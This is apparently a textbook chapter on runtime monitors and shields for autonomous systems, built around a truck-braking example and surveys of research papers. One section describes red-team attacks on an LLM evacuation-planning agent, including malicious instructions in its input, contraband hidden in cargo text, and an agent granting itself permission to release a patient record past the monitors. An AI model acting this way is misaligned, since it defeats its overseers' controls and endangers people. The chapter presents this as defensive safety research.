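This example again assumes that the brakes never fail twice in a row. The monitor predicts what happens if the truck brakes from now on. The table shows the run in which the truck accelerates, the first and third brake commands fail, and the second works.

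| v | d | Plain monitor | Predictive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | undecided | safe, stopping takes at most 4 cells |
| 3 | 5 | undecided | violation possible, stopping may take 9 cells |
| 3 | 2 | undecided | violation certain, stopping takes at least 3 cells |
| 2 | 0 | undecided | violation certain |
| 2 | −2 | violated | violated |

The warning at v = 3 and d = 5 has a lead time of three steps before the violation. If each brake command fails with probability 0.1 unless the previous one failed, the truck runs off the end in 10.9 per cent of runs from this state, so the other 89.1 per cent of warnings would be false alarms. A monitor that waited until the violation was certain would raise no false alarms, but its alarm would come too late to prevent the violation.

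The absence of a warning is only as reliable as the monitor's model. At v = 2 and d = 4, the monitor gives no warning, although two brake failures in a row would make the accident certain. "Runtime monitors that watch the environment model" covers how to detect that the brakes have violated the model's assumption.

### When the monitor cannot measure the state

The truck's monitor knew the speed and distance exactly. If something important is hidden, the monitor can keep a belief, which gives each possible state s a probability b(s). After a new observation z, it updates the belief and then averages the risk:

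$$b'(s') \propto O(z \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s)\, b(s), \qquad \text{risk} = \sum_{s'} b'(s')\, r_h(s').$$

P is the probability of moving from s to s′, O is the probability of observing z in s′, and r_h(s′) is the probability of a violation within the next h steps. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk exceeds a threshold.

Suppose brake commands fail 10 per cent of the time on a wet track and 1 per cent on a dry one, and the truck can't detect which it is on. The belief starts at one half for each. If the truck reaches v = 3 and d = 5 by accelerating, the belief doesn't change, and the risk is 6.4 per cent, the average of 11.8 per cent on a wet track and 1.0 per cent on a dry one. If it instead reaches that state because a brake command failed at v = 3 and d = 8, the probability of a wet track rises to 10/11 and the risk to 10.8 per cent. With a threshold of 8 per cent, only the second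 history triggers an alarm, although speed and distance are the same. A horizon of five steps is enough here because by then the truck has either stopped or left the line.

### Learning the monitor's model

In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) use simulated runs to learn a range for each transition probability in a Markov model. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with these ranges and the observations so far. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than that reported by a monitor that knows the true model.

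In operation, the monitor reads only the noisy observations, but the training runs also contain the hidden variables. Each range starts out almost as wide as 0 to 1 and has the weight of n imaginary observations. If an outcome then occurs k times in N real observations, and its frequency lies within the range, each end I of the range moves to

$$\frac{nI + k}{n + N}.$$

If new data contradict the range, the method gives the older data slightly less weight. For the log of 100 brake commands with four failures, a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 with n = 10 becomes 0.037 to 0.126.

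Skurka and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the ranges shrink to the true probabilities and the monitor converges to the ideal one. The proof assumes that the learned model has the same states as the real system, so someone must know these states in advance. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that a range based on limited data contains the true probability. In the truck example, the width of the range shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the random error in the observed frequency, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the true failure rate is 0.04, the upper end of the range after 10,000 commands falls below it in about 31 per cent of logs, though usually only slightly. The confidence intervals described earlier are wider because they allow for this random error.

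Ordinary sampling adds little data about rare states. The method therefore computes the lowest and highest possible risk for each test trace. If the gap between them is too large, it samples more runs from the part of the environment related to that trace. This produced better monitors from the same amount of data on some benchmarks and made little difference on others.

The benchmarks included a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway and a robot avoiding another robot. All the benchmarks are known models, so Skurka and colleagues could calculate the ideal monitor and compare the learned ones with it. They also tested two model-free monitors, which learn to predict risk directly from observations, giving them as many samples as the new method used. One was a simple regression, and the other combined a neural network with conformal prediction, covered in "What a set of passed tests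 shows". Both were much less accurate than the new method. Skurka and colleagues say the conformal monitor did poorly because its design assumes deterministic dynamics.

This comparison favours the new method because it also receives the list of states and possible transitions. When the learner lacked some of the variables, its monitor for a snakes-and-ladders game missed more dangerous traces than the ideal monitor at some alarm thresholds, although the regression did far worse. The ranges clearly help. On one robot benchmark, a monitor with single estimates understated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the monitor with ranges almost always overstated it. For a landing model with 10,760 states, however, every method's risk estimates were far from the ideal ones, and a model with 21,520 states exceeded the 12-hour limit.

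### Monitoring the agent's own value estimates

A monitor can also work without the environment's state. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents SMARLA, a companion to the test generator STARLA. Both tools group states by the agent's value estimates, or Q-values. SMARLA then uses a learned model to predict, from the groups visited so far, whether the episode will end in a violation. The case studies are Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and highway driving.

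The prediction comes with a confidence interval, and an alarm rule can compare either end of the interval, or the prediction itself, with a threshold. Suppose the predicted probability of a violation is 40 per cent, the interval runs from 20 to 60, and the threshold is 50. A rule that uses the upper end raises the alarm now. One that uses the prediction would raise it later, if at all, and one that uses the lower end later still. Raising the alarm later reduces false alarms but leaves less time to react before a violation.

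SMARLA is judged on how well it predicts violations, and an episode counts as a violation if the agent reaches an unsafe state, whatever its Q-values are. But SMARLA bases its predictions on the Q-values, which reflect only what the agent has learned to respond to. If the truck's controller has never run on a wet track and has no sensor for one, its Q-values at v = 3 and d = 5 are the same on wet and dry tracks, so SMARLA makes the same prediction for both.

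### Shields as a safety game

A warning at v = 3 and d = 5 comes after the truck has accelerated, whereas a shield checks the acceleration before it happens. To build a shield, a program treats the run as a game in which the controller picks an action and the environment then picks any outcome that the model allows. The program starts with the set of all states that satisfy the property. It deletes every state where each action has at least one outcome outside the set, and repeats this until no such state remains. In every state that is left, at least one action keeps the truck inside the set whatever the environment does. The shield allows only those actions.

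The remaining states are the safe states that Jain and colleagues use to decide whether a failure was avoidable, and the actions forbidden in them are faults. If the brakes never fail twice in a row, the shield forbids the truck from accelerating at v = 2 and d = 8. It allows braking or holding speed, and holding speed leads to v = 2 and d = 6. The controller can hold its speed until d = 4, where the shield allows only braking.

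Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) note in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* that a shield's guarantee requires a complete and accurate model of everything relevant to safety. A shield that assumes perfect brakes would allow the acceleration at d = 8, while one that assumes the brakes may always fail would have no safe action to allow once the truck is moving. The shield also needs an accurate reading of the current state. If the distance sensor reads two cells too high, the truck starts braking at d = 2 instead of d = 4, and a single brake failure takes it off the line.

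In a probabilistic model, an action is rarely completely safe, so a shield needs a threshold. Tappler and colleagues calculate the highest probability of staying safe for h steps after each action. The shield blocks an action if this probability is less than λ times that of the safest action. For example, suppose the truck is at v = 2 and d = 8, λ is 0.95, and the horizon covers the whole run. If brake commands fail 10 per cent of the time, the truck stays on the line with probability 0.88 after accelerating and almost 1 after braking, so the shield blocks the acceleration. If they fail 1 per cent of the time, the probability after accelerating is 0.99, and the shield allows it.

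The horizon can matter as much as the failure rate. Tappler and colleagues used h = 2 in their experiments. The truck can't run off the end within two steps of starting to accelerate, so a shield with that horizon would allow the acceleration even with the less reliable brakes. Blocking it would require a horizon of four steps.

### Shields from a model that is still being learned

Tappler and colleagues start without a model of the environment. An agent explores a grid with slippery tiles and pits, and at first the shield allows every action. After every 1,000 training episodes, the automata-learning algorithm behind CASTLE builds a new MDP from all the episodes recorded so far, and a program computes a new shield from it. The shield's only inputs are the terrain under the agent and which neighbouring tiles are pits. The simulated grid determines whether the agent has fallen into a pit,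 so the learned model does not affect how violations are counted.

During training, the method assumes that an untried action leaves the agent's safety unchanged, because otherwise the shield would block exploration. The shield can therefore prevent only the kinds of accident that the recordings already contain, and agents with and without it kept falling into pits in the early episodes. For the shield used after training, Tappler and colleagues propose counting an untried action as a violation instead.

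The shield's benefit depended on the grid. In the fourth-smallest of eight zigzag layouts, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes and fell into fewer pits from then on, while unshielded agents needed about twice as many. In the two largest, unshielded agents still didn't reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest layouts or in another group of grids, where the agents found safe paths by themselves.

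In the largest zigzag layout, the number of violations still varied widely across the 30 repetitions when training ended. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some of the learned models lacked safety-relevant information. A model of the truck has this problem if its log contains no brake failure at speed 3. In that model, the brakes always work at that speed, so a shield based on it may allow the acceleration at d = 8.

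### Household robots and the price of stopping

In some newer systems, a language model chooses the actions. *ProbGuard* describes a monitor for a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The monitor reads a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. For each task, Wang and colleagues use 30 recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from one combination of these conditions to another. At every step, the monitor looks up the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If that probability is below a threshold, the monitor stops the run or adds a warning to the model's prompt.

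| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stops below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stops below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stops below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stops below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| adds a warning below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

With a threshold of 0.9, stopping the run when the monitor raises an alarm cuts unsafe runs by 94 per cent, but it also cuts completed tasks by 82 per cent. An alarm that went off in every run would have nearly the same effect. Adding a warning instead works better because the agent can still finish the task after a false alarm. This cuts unsafe runs by 65 per cent and completed tasks by 20 per cent.

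Wang and colleagues do not mention a separate judge of what was unsafe in the household tasks. The safety rules and the monitor's conditions both come from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, so both the monitor and the score could miss a hazard that the benchmark's rules omit.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. Here the simulator recorded when each violation occurred. With a threshold of 0.3, there were no false alarms on safe recordings from six scenarios, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violations. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless because one check takes about 0.1 seconds. The longest lead time in the study, 38.66 seconds, required a threshold of 0.7, at which every safe recording also triggered an alarm.

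### Laboratory rules written for people

An expert has to write the household monitor's conditions. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from laboratory rules in ordinary language, such as not to mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite. A fine-tuned language model translates each rule into fixed fields, including the substances, the actions it applies to and the condition to check. A compiler then turns these fields into a monitor. Before each action of a simulated robot, the monitor reads the contents, volumes and temperatures of the containers and the robot's position and speed, then allows, changes or blocks the action. The simulator supplies these values directly, whereas a real laboratory would have to measure them.

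In a test with 70 scripted unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones, monitors compiled from the model's translations caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios. Monitors compiled from correct, human-checked translations caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards that none of LabGuard's check types cover, such as reactions that give off heat, so a better translation wouldn't catch them.

Yang and colleagues report that LabGuard reduced unsafe events from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. The higher figure comes from monitors compiled with an untuned language model, so the comparison measures the benefit of better translation, not of having monitors. In the main simulator runs, the safety layer itself logged the violations. A separate pouring test compared runs with and without the safety layer. Yang and colleagues call the judge in that test independent, but according to their appendix it replayed each run through the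 same compiled checks, so an accident outside those checks would not appear in the score.

### Several monitors on one mission

A run can break a rule through a combination of actions that each look acceptable. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the free text of the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across. One monitor checks locations and where patient records could travel, another checks the order and timing of past events, and a third searches text for suspicious words. All three use the same record of the agent's tool calls and the same simulated world.

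The system first applies each call to a copy of the simulated world, and carries it out only if the monitors' combined verdict permits it. The rules concern only the past and the present, so the monitors can decide each one immediately, but the rules can't express a requirement about the future, such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility".

Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks on the medical mission. Seven succeeded against any single monitor and three against the best pair. None succeeded against all three monitors with a strict policy that also blocks suspected violations, and this system blocked no calls in nine harmless runs. Zero successes in nine attacks is still compatible with a success rate of up to 30 per cent. The system also missed no attacks in 400 randomised scenarios based on the same attack types, which lowers that limit to 1.8 per cent for these types.

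In a further 400 runs, a scripted planner that didn't know the rules broke them 77 per cent of the time without the monitors and never with them. Adding the monitors reduced the share of runs in which it delivered the patient's record from 100 to 85 per cent. All the failed deliveries were in runs where no permitted destination was reachable, so blocking them was correct. In a small test with a language model as the planner and malicious instructions in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the monitors and in none of 12 with them.

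The simulated world supplied both the monitors' input and the evidence of a violation, so that evidence is not independent of what the monitors observed. The established tool MonPoly agreed with the timing monitor at every step, but this comparison tests only whether the monitor applies its rules correctly. Kekatos and colleagues found other defects by trying to bypass the system. Three tools could put a patient record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. The agent could also grant itself permission to release a record and then release it, until Kekatos and colleagues changed the rules to accept only permissions issued by someone else.

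## Runtime monitors that watch the environment model

The truck's predictive monitor is reliable only if the brakes never fail twice in a row. Another kind of monitor checks that assumption. It raises an alarm when the environment does something the model doesn't allow, even if the truck is far from the end of the line.

### Checking each step against a verified model

With a nondeterministic model, the monitor only has to test whether the new state is among the outcomes that the model lists. Suppose a brake command takes the moving truck from v and d to v′ and d′, and let c be 1 if the previous brake command failed and 0 otherwise. The step agrees with "never two failures running" exactly when

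$$d' = d - v' \quad\text{and}\quad \bigl(v' = v-1 \;\text{ or }\; (v' = v \text{ and } c = 0)\bigr).$$

The condition for holding speed is v′ = v and d′ = d − v. A parked truck that starts rolling down a slope violates this condition in the first step, even though the model doesn't include slopes. The monitor can't distinguish a slope from a push by another vehicle, but it shows that the proof no longer applies.

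*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such conditions automatically from models that engineers have already proved safe, in which control decisions alternate with differential equations for the motion. It produces an arithmetic formula over the measurements before and after a step, and a proof that whenever the formula is true, the model has a run from the first state to the second. The safety proof covers every state the model can reach, so it also covers the new state, as *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains. This is the induction used earlier for over-approximations, but the monitor checks at each step what the tester previously had to assume.

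One ModelPlex monitor checks the controller's action before the machine carries it out, much as a shield does. A second checks the resulting motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts this with the older Simplex design, in which a trusted backup controller takes over when the main one misbehaves. Simplex monitors check the safety of the control decisions, while ModelPlex monitors check the whole model, including its physics. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned verified models into executable controllers and monitors, and tried them on ordinary robot hardware. The match between the physical environment and the model remains unproved, and the monitors check it during operation.

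A check on the motion can detect a departure only after it has happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) shows that the alarm comes as early as possible, and that the system could recover in the model if the fallback took over at the start of the violation. Whether the alarm helps the truck depends on the margin. If the truck starts braking at v = 2 and d = 8 and two commands fail, the alarm comes at d = 4, and the truck needs only one more cell to stop once the brakes work again. If it starts braking at d = 4, which the assumption permits, the same two failures mean the alarm comes at v = 2 and d = 0, when even perfect brakes can't stop it in time.

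### One description for the proof and the monitor

If engineers write the environment model and the monitor separately, the monitor may check something other than what the proof assumed. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generate both from a single trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events can occur. Their example is a cruise-control program with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is pressing the brake, and whether the driver is pressing the accelerator.

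When Ferrando and colleagues allowed the inputs to occur in any combination, the model checker explored 949 states in about 20 minutes. Assuming that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once reduced the search to 355 states and less than five minutes.

They also changed the program so that it always obeys the driver. The new version fails in the unrestricted model, since a driver who keeps accelerating in danger prevents the car from braking, but it passes under the two assumptions. In a motorway simulator, a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could cause a crash, and the monitor reported the broken assumption as soon as the driver did so. During testing, engineers can use such a report to see which assumption to revise before they repeat the proof. If an assumption breaks on the road, something has to take over the car. Unlike Mitsch and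 Platzer, Ferrando and colleagues had not yet proved that their generated model matches the formula it came from.

### Conditions under which a component may be trusted

Nobody can specify in advance the conditions under which a neural network that relies on camera images will work. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) learn these conditions from simulations. Their example is TaxiNet, the network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position. Păsăreanu and colleagues' monitor for TaxiNet, which they derived from a weakest assumption, uses the network's estimates. The monitor by Torfah and colleagues instead uses the time of day, the weather and other facts that the aircraft can determine without the network or its camera. It ignores the estimates and the camera images because a failing network provides poor evidence of its own failure.

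The training data came from 500 runs in a flight simulator. The plane had to come within 2.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there. Torfah and colleagues labelled each moment by whether the plane would mostly meet this requirement during a ten-step period starting five steps later. The five-step gap gives the monitor time to act. They trained a decision tree on these labels and weighted the errors so that it would miss fewer dangerous situations, though it would raise more false alarms.

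The first monitor mostly raised alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the plane's own shadow confused the network. With this monitor, the plane still left the runway in many runs, always near the markers at 1,000 feet, where skid marks covered the centre line. The monitor had no input for skid marks. A second monitor with that input switched to the backup controller after ten steps on the marks, and back to the network once the plane had passed them. The backup was a simple stand-in for a human pilot. Torfah and colleagues show example runs but don't give error rates.

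### Betting against a probabilistic model

An interval MDP rules out few observations. If brake commands may fail with any probability from 0.01 to 0.1, even five failures in a row are possible. No single step contradicts the model, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps. It can't repeat an ordinary 5 per cent significance test after every step, because a false alarm is practically certain in a long enough run.

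Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, treat the monitor as a gambler who bets against the model. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes everything at each step. Before the step, it fixes a payoff e(x) for every possible next state x. The bet is fair if the expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution p in the set U that the model allows at that point:

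$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[e(x)] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } p \in U.$$

The wealth after t steps is the product of the payoffs received, and the monitor raises an alarm when

$$W_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} e_i(x_i) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

For α = 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

If the model is right, fair bets cannot raise the monitor's expected wealth above 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 5 per cent chance of being 20 or more, which limits false alarms at any single moment. The same limit covers the whole run if the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 20. Its wealth then stays fixed, so every run that ever reached the threshold is still at or above it at any later time. The probability of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long the run lasts. Jean Ville proved this result in 1939. Kurečka and colleagues add that, for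 interval models and some more general ones, for every monitor with this guarantee there is a betting monitor that never raises its alarm later than that monitor does.

Suppose the truck's brakes really fail 30 per cent of the time. Let the monitor's payoff be 3 for a failure and 7/9 for a success. At a failure probability of 0.1, the expected payoff is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, and at lower probabilities it is smaller, so the bet is fair. With the real brakes, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

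$$0.3\,\ln 3 + 0.7\,\ln\tfrac{7}{9} \approx 0.154$$

per command. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 20 commands. For example, six failures in 20 commands give a wealth of 21.6.

The logarithm matters because each payoff multiplies the monitor's wealth. Payoffs of 10 for a failure and 0 for a success are also fair, and with the real brakes the expected payoff is 3, but the monitor's wealth drops to zero the first time the brakes work.

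The payoffs of 3 and 7/9 come from dividing a guessed probability by the nearest probability the model allows: 0.3/0.1 for a failure and 0.7/0.9 for a success. In practice, nobody knows in advance that 0.3 is the right guess. With a guess of 0.5, the payoffs are 5 and 5/9, and the alarm takes about 42 commands. A monitor can also split its starting wealth equally between the two guesses. Its total wealth then reaches 20 by the time the better bet has multiplied its stake by 40, which takes about 24 commands. Kurečka and colleagues use this method with 300 randomly chosen betting rules.

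### An alarm that comes after the accident

At a failure rate of 0.3, the truck has a 42 per cent risk of running off the end each time it tries to stop from v = 3 and d = 5. Twenty brake commands are enough for about six stops, and the truck has only a 3.8 per cent chance of surviving six in a row, so the accident usually comes before the alarm. If a fleet of such trucks sent its data to one monitor, two or three of them would typically run off before it raised the alarm.

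A safety margin gives the monitor more time. For the cautious controller that always has 9 cells left at speed 3, the risk per stop is 9.4 per cent. It makes about five stops in twenty commands and survives all five with a probability of 61 per cent. Engineers can also collect the evidence where failures do no harm, for example by braking 20 times at low speed in the middle of the line before each shift. This works only if the brakes fail as often at low speed as at speed 3.

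The delay is much longer if the brakes deteriorate after a good period. Suppose five of the first 100 commands fail, which agrees with the model. The fixed bet of 3 and 7/9 then leaves the monitor with about a hundred-millionth of its starting wealth. If the failure rate now jumps to 0.3, the alarm takes about 140 more commands instead of 20. Kurečka and colleagues point out that the same bets can form a detector for changes at an unknown time. In the simplest version, a new gambler starts with fresh money at every step. Each new gambler could also win by luck, so the detector limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one.

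### What the monitor bets on

How quickly a monitor detects a mismatch also depends on which facts it uses. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of an agent on a line of 13 cells that tries to move left nine times out of ten and right otherwise. According to the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and a failed move takes the agent the opposite way. In the actual environment, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm at α = 5 per cent.

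| What the bets depend on | Best fixed rule | Rule learned during the run |
|---|---|---|
| the true probabilities (for reference only) | 130 | – |
| position of the current and next cell | 175 | 350 |
| only the probability that the model gave to the outcome | 650 | 1,200 |
| each cell, action and next cell separately | – | 2,100 |

A monitor that bets on individual transitions can in principle detect any mismatch with the environment model, but it has to detect the same wind separately in every cell. Betting on position instead lets it combine the evidence from all cells.

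The bets in the third row use scores, a method that Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Alignment Monitoring*. They learn quickly because they have few parameters, but they miss some mismatches. The outcomes to which the model gives a probability of 0.75 occur 95 per cent of the time for one direction and 55 per cent for the other. If the agent moves left and right equally often, these average exactly 75 per cent, so a monitor that uses only the predicted probabilities will never detect the mismatch.

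For the truck, suppose the model gives a failure probability of 0.1 at every speed, but the true values are 0.2 at speed 3, 0.1 at speed 2 and zero at speed 1. About 10 per cent of all commands still fail, as the model predicts, so a score-based monitor can detect almost nothing. But failures at speed 3 are the fatal ones, and the true risk of a stop from v = 3 and d = 5 is 20.8 per cent, not the predicted 11.8 per cent.

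Kurečka and colleagues tested these designs on 925 combinations of 23 environments with different models, running each combination 300 times for 10,000 steps. In the 148 cases where the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. In the other 777, an oracle that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. The monitor with 300 betting rules missed 5.0 per cent of these runs, the score-based monitor 15.8 per cent and the transition-by-transition monitor 21.5 per cent.

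On 25 grid problems with wind, giving the first monitor the agent's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the mismatch. It then detected the mismatch in 5.6 times as many runs as the transition-by-transition monitor. These problems suit a monitor with coordinates because the wind pushes the agent along the coordinates that the monitor receives. Coordinates would help less in detecting brakes that fail when hot.

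### An interval instead of an alarm

Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor to measure how well a model predicts rather than to declare it wrong. One of their scores is the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If the truck's model predicts a failure with probability 0.1, a success scores 0.02 and a failure scores 1.62. The expected score is 0.18 if the true failure rate is 0.1, and 0.50 if it is 0.3. After every step, the monitor reports an interval for the average expected score. With high probability, all the intervals are correct, even in an unlimited run.

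The intervals start out wide. At 95 per cent confidence and a failure rate of 0.3, their formula would need roughly 200 brake commands to exclude a score of 0.18. The bet above needed 20, but it was based on a correct guess.

A score is hard to interpret alone, so a second version of the monitor compares the model with a reference model. Henzinger and colleagues tested this version on eight standard benchmarks, with the true model as one of the references. When they inverted the model's probabilities, so that rare outcomes became common, the monitor rated the true model higher after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they only added a little random noise, it took 71 to 105 observations on five benchmarks and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three.

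A third version gives some predictions more weight than others. A truck monitor that counted only commands at speed 3 would record failures 20 per cent of the time instead of 10. It would therefore detect the mismatch that the plain score misses, but it would need a longer run because it leaves out all the other commands.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response is to switch to a fallback controller, as in the taxiing example. The fallback must not depend on the model that has just failed. For the truck, it could keep the speed at 1 and start braking with 9 cells left. The truck then leaves the line only after ten failures in a row. Even at a failure rate of 0.3, this happens about six times in a million stops.

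Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several environment models in case a monitor shows that one is wrong. Each model has its own safety proof and ModelPlex monitors. At every step, their algorithm discards the models that the last step contradicted and allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. They prove that the system stays safe if the true model is in the original set.

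Suppose the truck has a "dry" model, in which the brakes always work, and a "wet" model, in which every brake command fails the first time and works the second. Stopping from speed v then takes v(v − 1)/2 cells on a dry track and v² on a wet one. At v = 2 and d = 8, accelerating is safe only in the dry model, so the algorithm forbids it. Braking once is safe in both models and shows which one is right. A second version of the algorithm favours actions that help identify the right model in this way.

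If the second model were "the brakes may fail, but never twice in a row", working brakes would never contradict it, so the truck would have to keep the larger stopping distances forever, however reliable the brakes proved to be.

If two commands in a row fail, both the dry and the wet model are wrong, so no model is left. The published algorithm would then allow every action, because every action counts as safe under all models when there are no models. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the true model is in the set. An engineer who can't be sure of that should treat an empty set as an alarm and have the system switch to the fallback.

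Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a cruise control whose acceleration was off by an unknown factor. The method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for an earlier method. The set of models included the true one by design, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test what happens when the true model is missing.

### Repairing the assumptions behind a shield

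Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the environment model after it fails. They compute their shield from a list of assumptions about the environment and a list of requirements for the agent. When a step violates an assumption, the system pauses the agent and searches for weaker assumptions that agree with everything observed so far. If no controller can meet all the requirements under the new assumptions, the system weakens the requirements too. It then computes a new shield.

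In one test, an agent controls a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, and the shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the requirements conflict. The program resolves this by requiring the pump to run only when there is no methane.

The other test uses the video game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. In deployment, the oxygen starts to fall twice as fast once it reaches a certain level. The program keeps the requirement never to run out of oxygen and drops the requirement to rescue divers who are now too deep to reach.

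| Task | Shield | Runs that met the requirements | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine pump | original assumptions | 0% | −747 |
| Mine pump | repaired during operation | 100% | −765 |
| *Seaquest* | original assumptions | 0% | 0 |
| *Seaquest* | repaired during operation | 100% | 59 |
| *Seaquest* | built in advance for the faster oxygen loss | 100% | 76 |

The 100 per cent refers to the repaired requirements, which are weaker than the originals. In the mine, a run counts as a success even if the water stays high while there is methane. Georgescu and colleagues see an advantage in engineers being able to read each change in plain logic. They also note that the method needs a finite list of states and that repairs may be slow for large specifications.

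A repaired assumption is guaranteed to fit everything observed so far, but the next step may contradict it. After two brake failures in a row, the program could replace "never two failures in a row" with "never three", which raises the stopping distance at speed 3 from 9 cells to 15. The new limit is as much a guess as the old one. The method also pauses the agent during the repair, but a moving truck can't pause. If the second failure leaves the truck at v = 2 and d = 0, no assumption about the brakes makes it safe, so only the requirement to stay on the line is left to weaken.

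## Whether a guarantee holds in a different environment

Suppose the truck moves to a second depot, where rain often wets the track. The engineers would like to keep their results from the first depot, but each result has its own condition:

| Result at the first depot | Condition for keeping it at the second |
|---|---|
| Proof that the truck is safe if the brakes never fail twice running | The brakes there never fail twice running |
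| Risk of at most 11.8 per cent for failure rates from 0.01 to 0.1 | The failure rate there never exceeds 0.1 |
| Risk of at most 3 per cent after 100 clean runs | Runs there come from the same distribution |
| Simulated run in which a brake failure at speed 3 is fatal | The brakes there can fail at speed 3 |

A proof can still hold after a large change in the environment. Under the assumption, the controller that brakes at once from v = 2 and d = 8 needs at most 4 cells to stop, whether the brakes fail once a year or on every second command. Such a change in the failure rate would invalidate the bound from 100 clean runs.

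Engineers have to reproduce a simulated failure before they can conclude that the real truck could fail the same way. If the failure depends on a rare brake fault, they may have to repeat the run many times before the fault occurs. Disabling the brakes reproduces the run immediately, but the engineers still need evidence that the brakes can fail in service at the speed used in the run.

### Checking a model against data from the new environment

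An interval MDP carries over if the new environment's probabilities lie inside its intervals. Peper and colleagues estimate how likely that is, in five steps:

1. Build an interval MDP from recordings in the first environment, as in "Estimating an abstract environment from data".
2. Use a model checker to find β, the highest probability of a violation that the intervals allow.
3. Record runs in the new environment, sort them into the same cells, and count how often each size of perception error occurs in each cell.
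4. Turn the counts into a belief about the true error probabilities in that cell.
5. Calculate how much of this belief lies inside the model's intervals. The result is 1 − γ.

The belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It starts with one imaginary observation for every error range, which makes all lists equally plausible, and then adds the real counts. If four neighbouring ranges have 3, 7, 11 and 7 observations, their weights become 4, 8, 12 and 8, and the empty ranges keep a weight of 1. A program draws many random lists from this distribution and counts how many fit all the intervals.

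A brake command has only two outcomes, so the calculation for the truck reduces to a ratio of two integrals. With f failures in n commands and the interval from 0.01 to 0.1,

$$1-\gamma = \frac{\int_{0.01}^{0.1} p^f(1-p)^{n-f}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^f(1-p)^{n-f}\,dp}.$$

The table gives the results for 50 brake commands at the second depot.

| Failures in 50 commands | Probability that the rate is between 0.01 and 0.1 | Probability that the rate is at most 0.1 |
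|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 90% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% |

A low value of 1 − γ therefore does not always mean danger. With no failures, it is only 59 per cent, because the brakes may well be better than the model allows. Better brakes never raise the truck's risk, so for this example the engineers can use the last column instead. But in a model with many kinds of perception error, it is often unclear which changes are improvements.

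### Reading the nested guarantee

The complete result is nested like the guarantee for the first depot, but its outer probability is now a belief:

$$\Pr_{\text{belief}}\Bigl[\;\Pr_{\text{run}}(\text{the run is safe}) \ge 1-\beta\;\Bigr] \ge 1-\gamma.$$

After two failures in 50 commands, the engineers can be 88 per cent sure that the truck runs off the end in at most 11.8 per cent of stops from v = 3 and d = 5. The 88 per cent is their degree of belief about one fixed depot. Together, the two figures imply that the probability of the truck staying on the line at the next stop is at least 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78 per cent.

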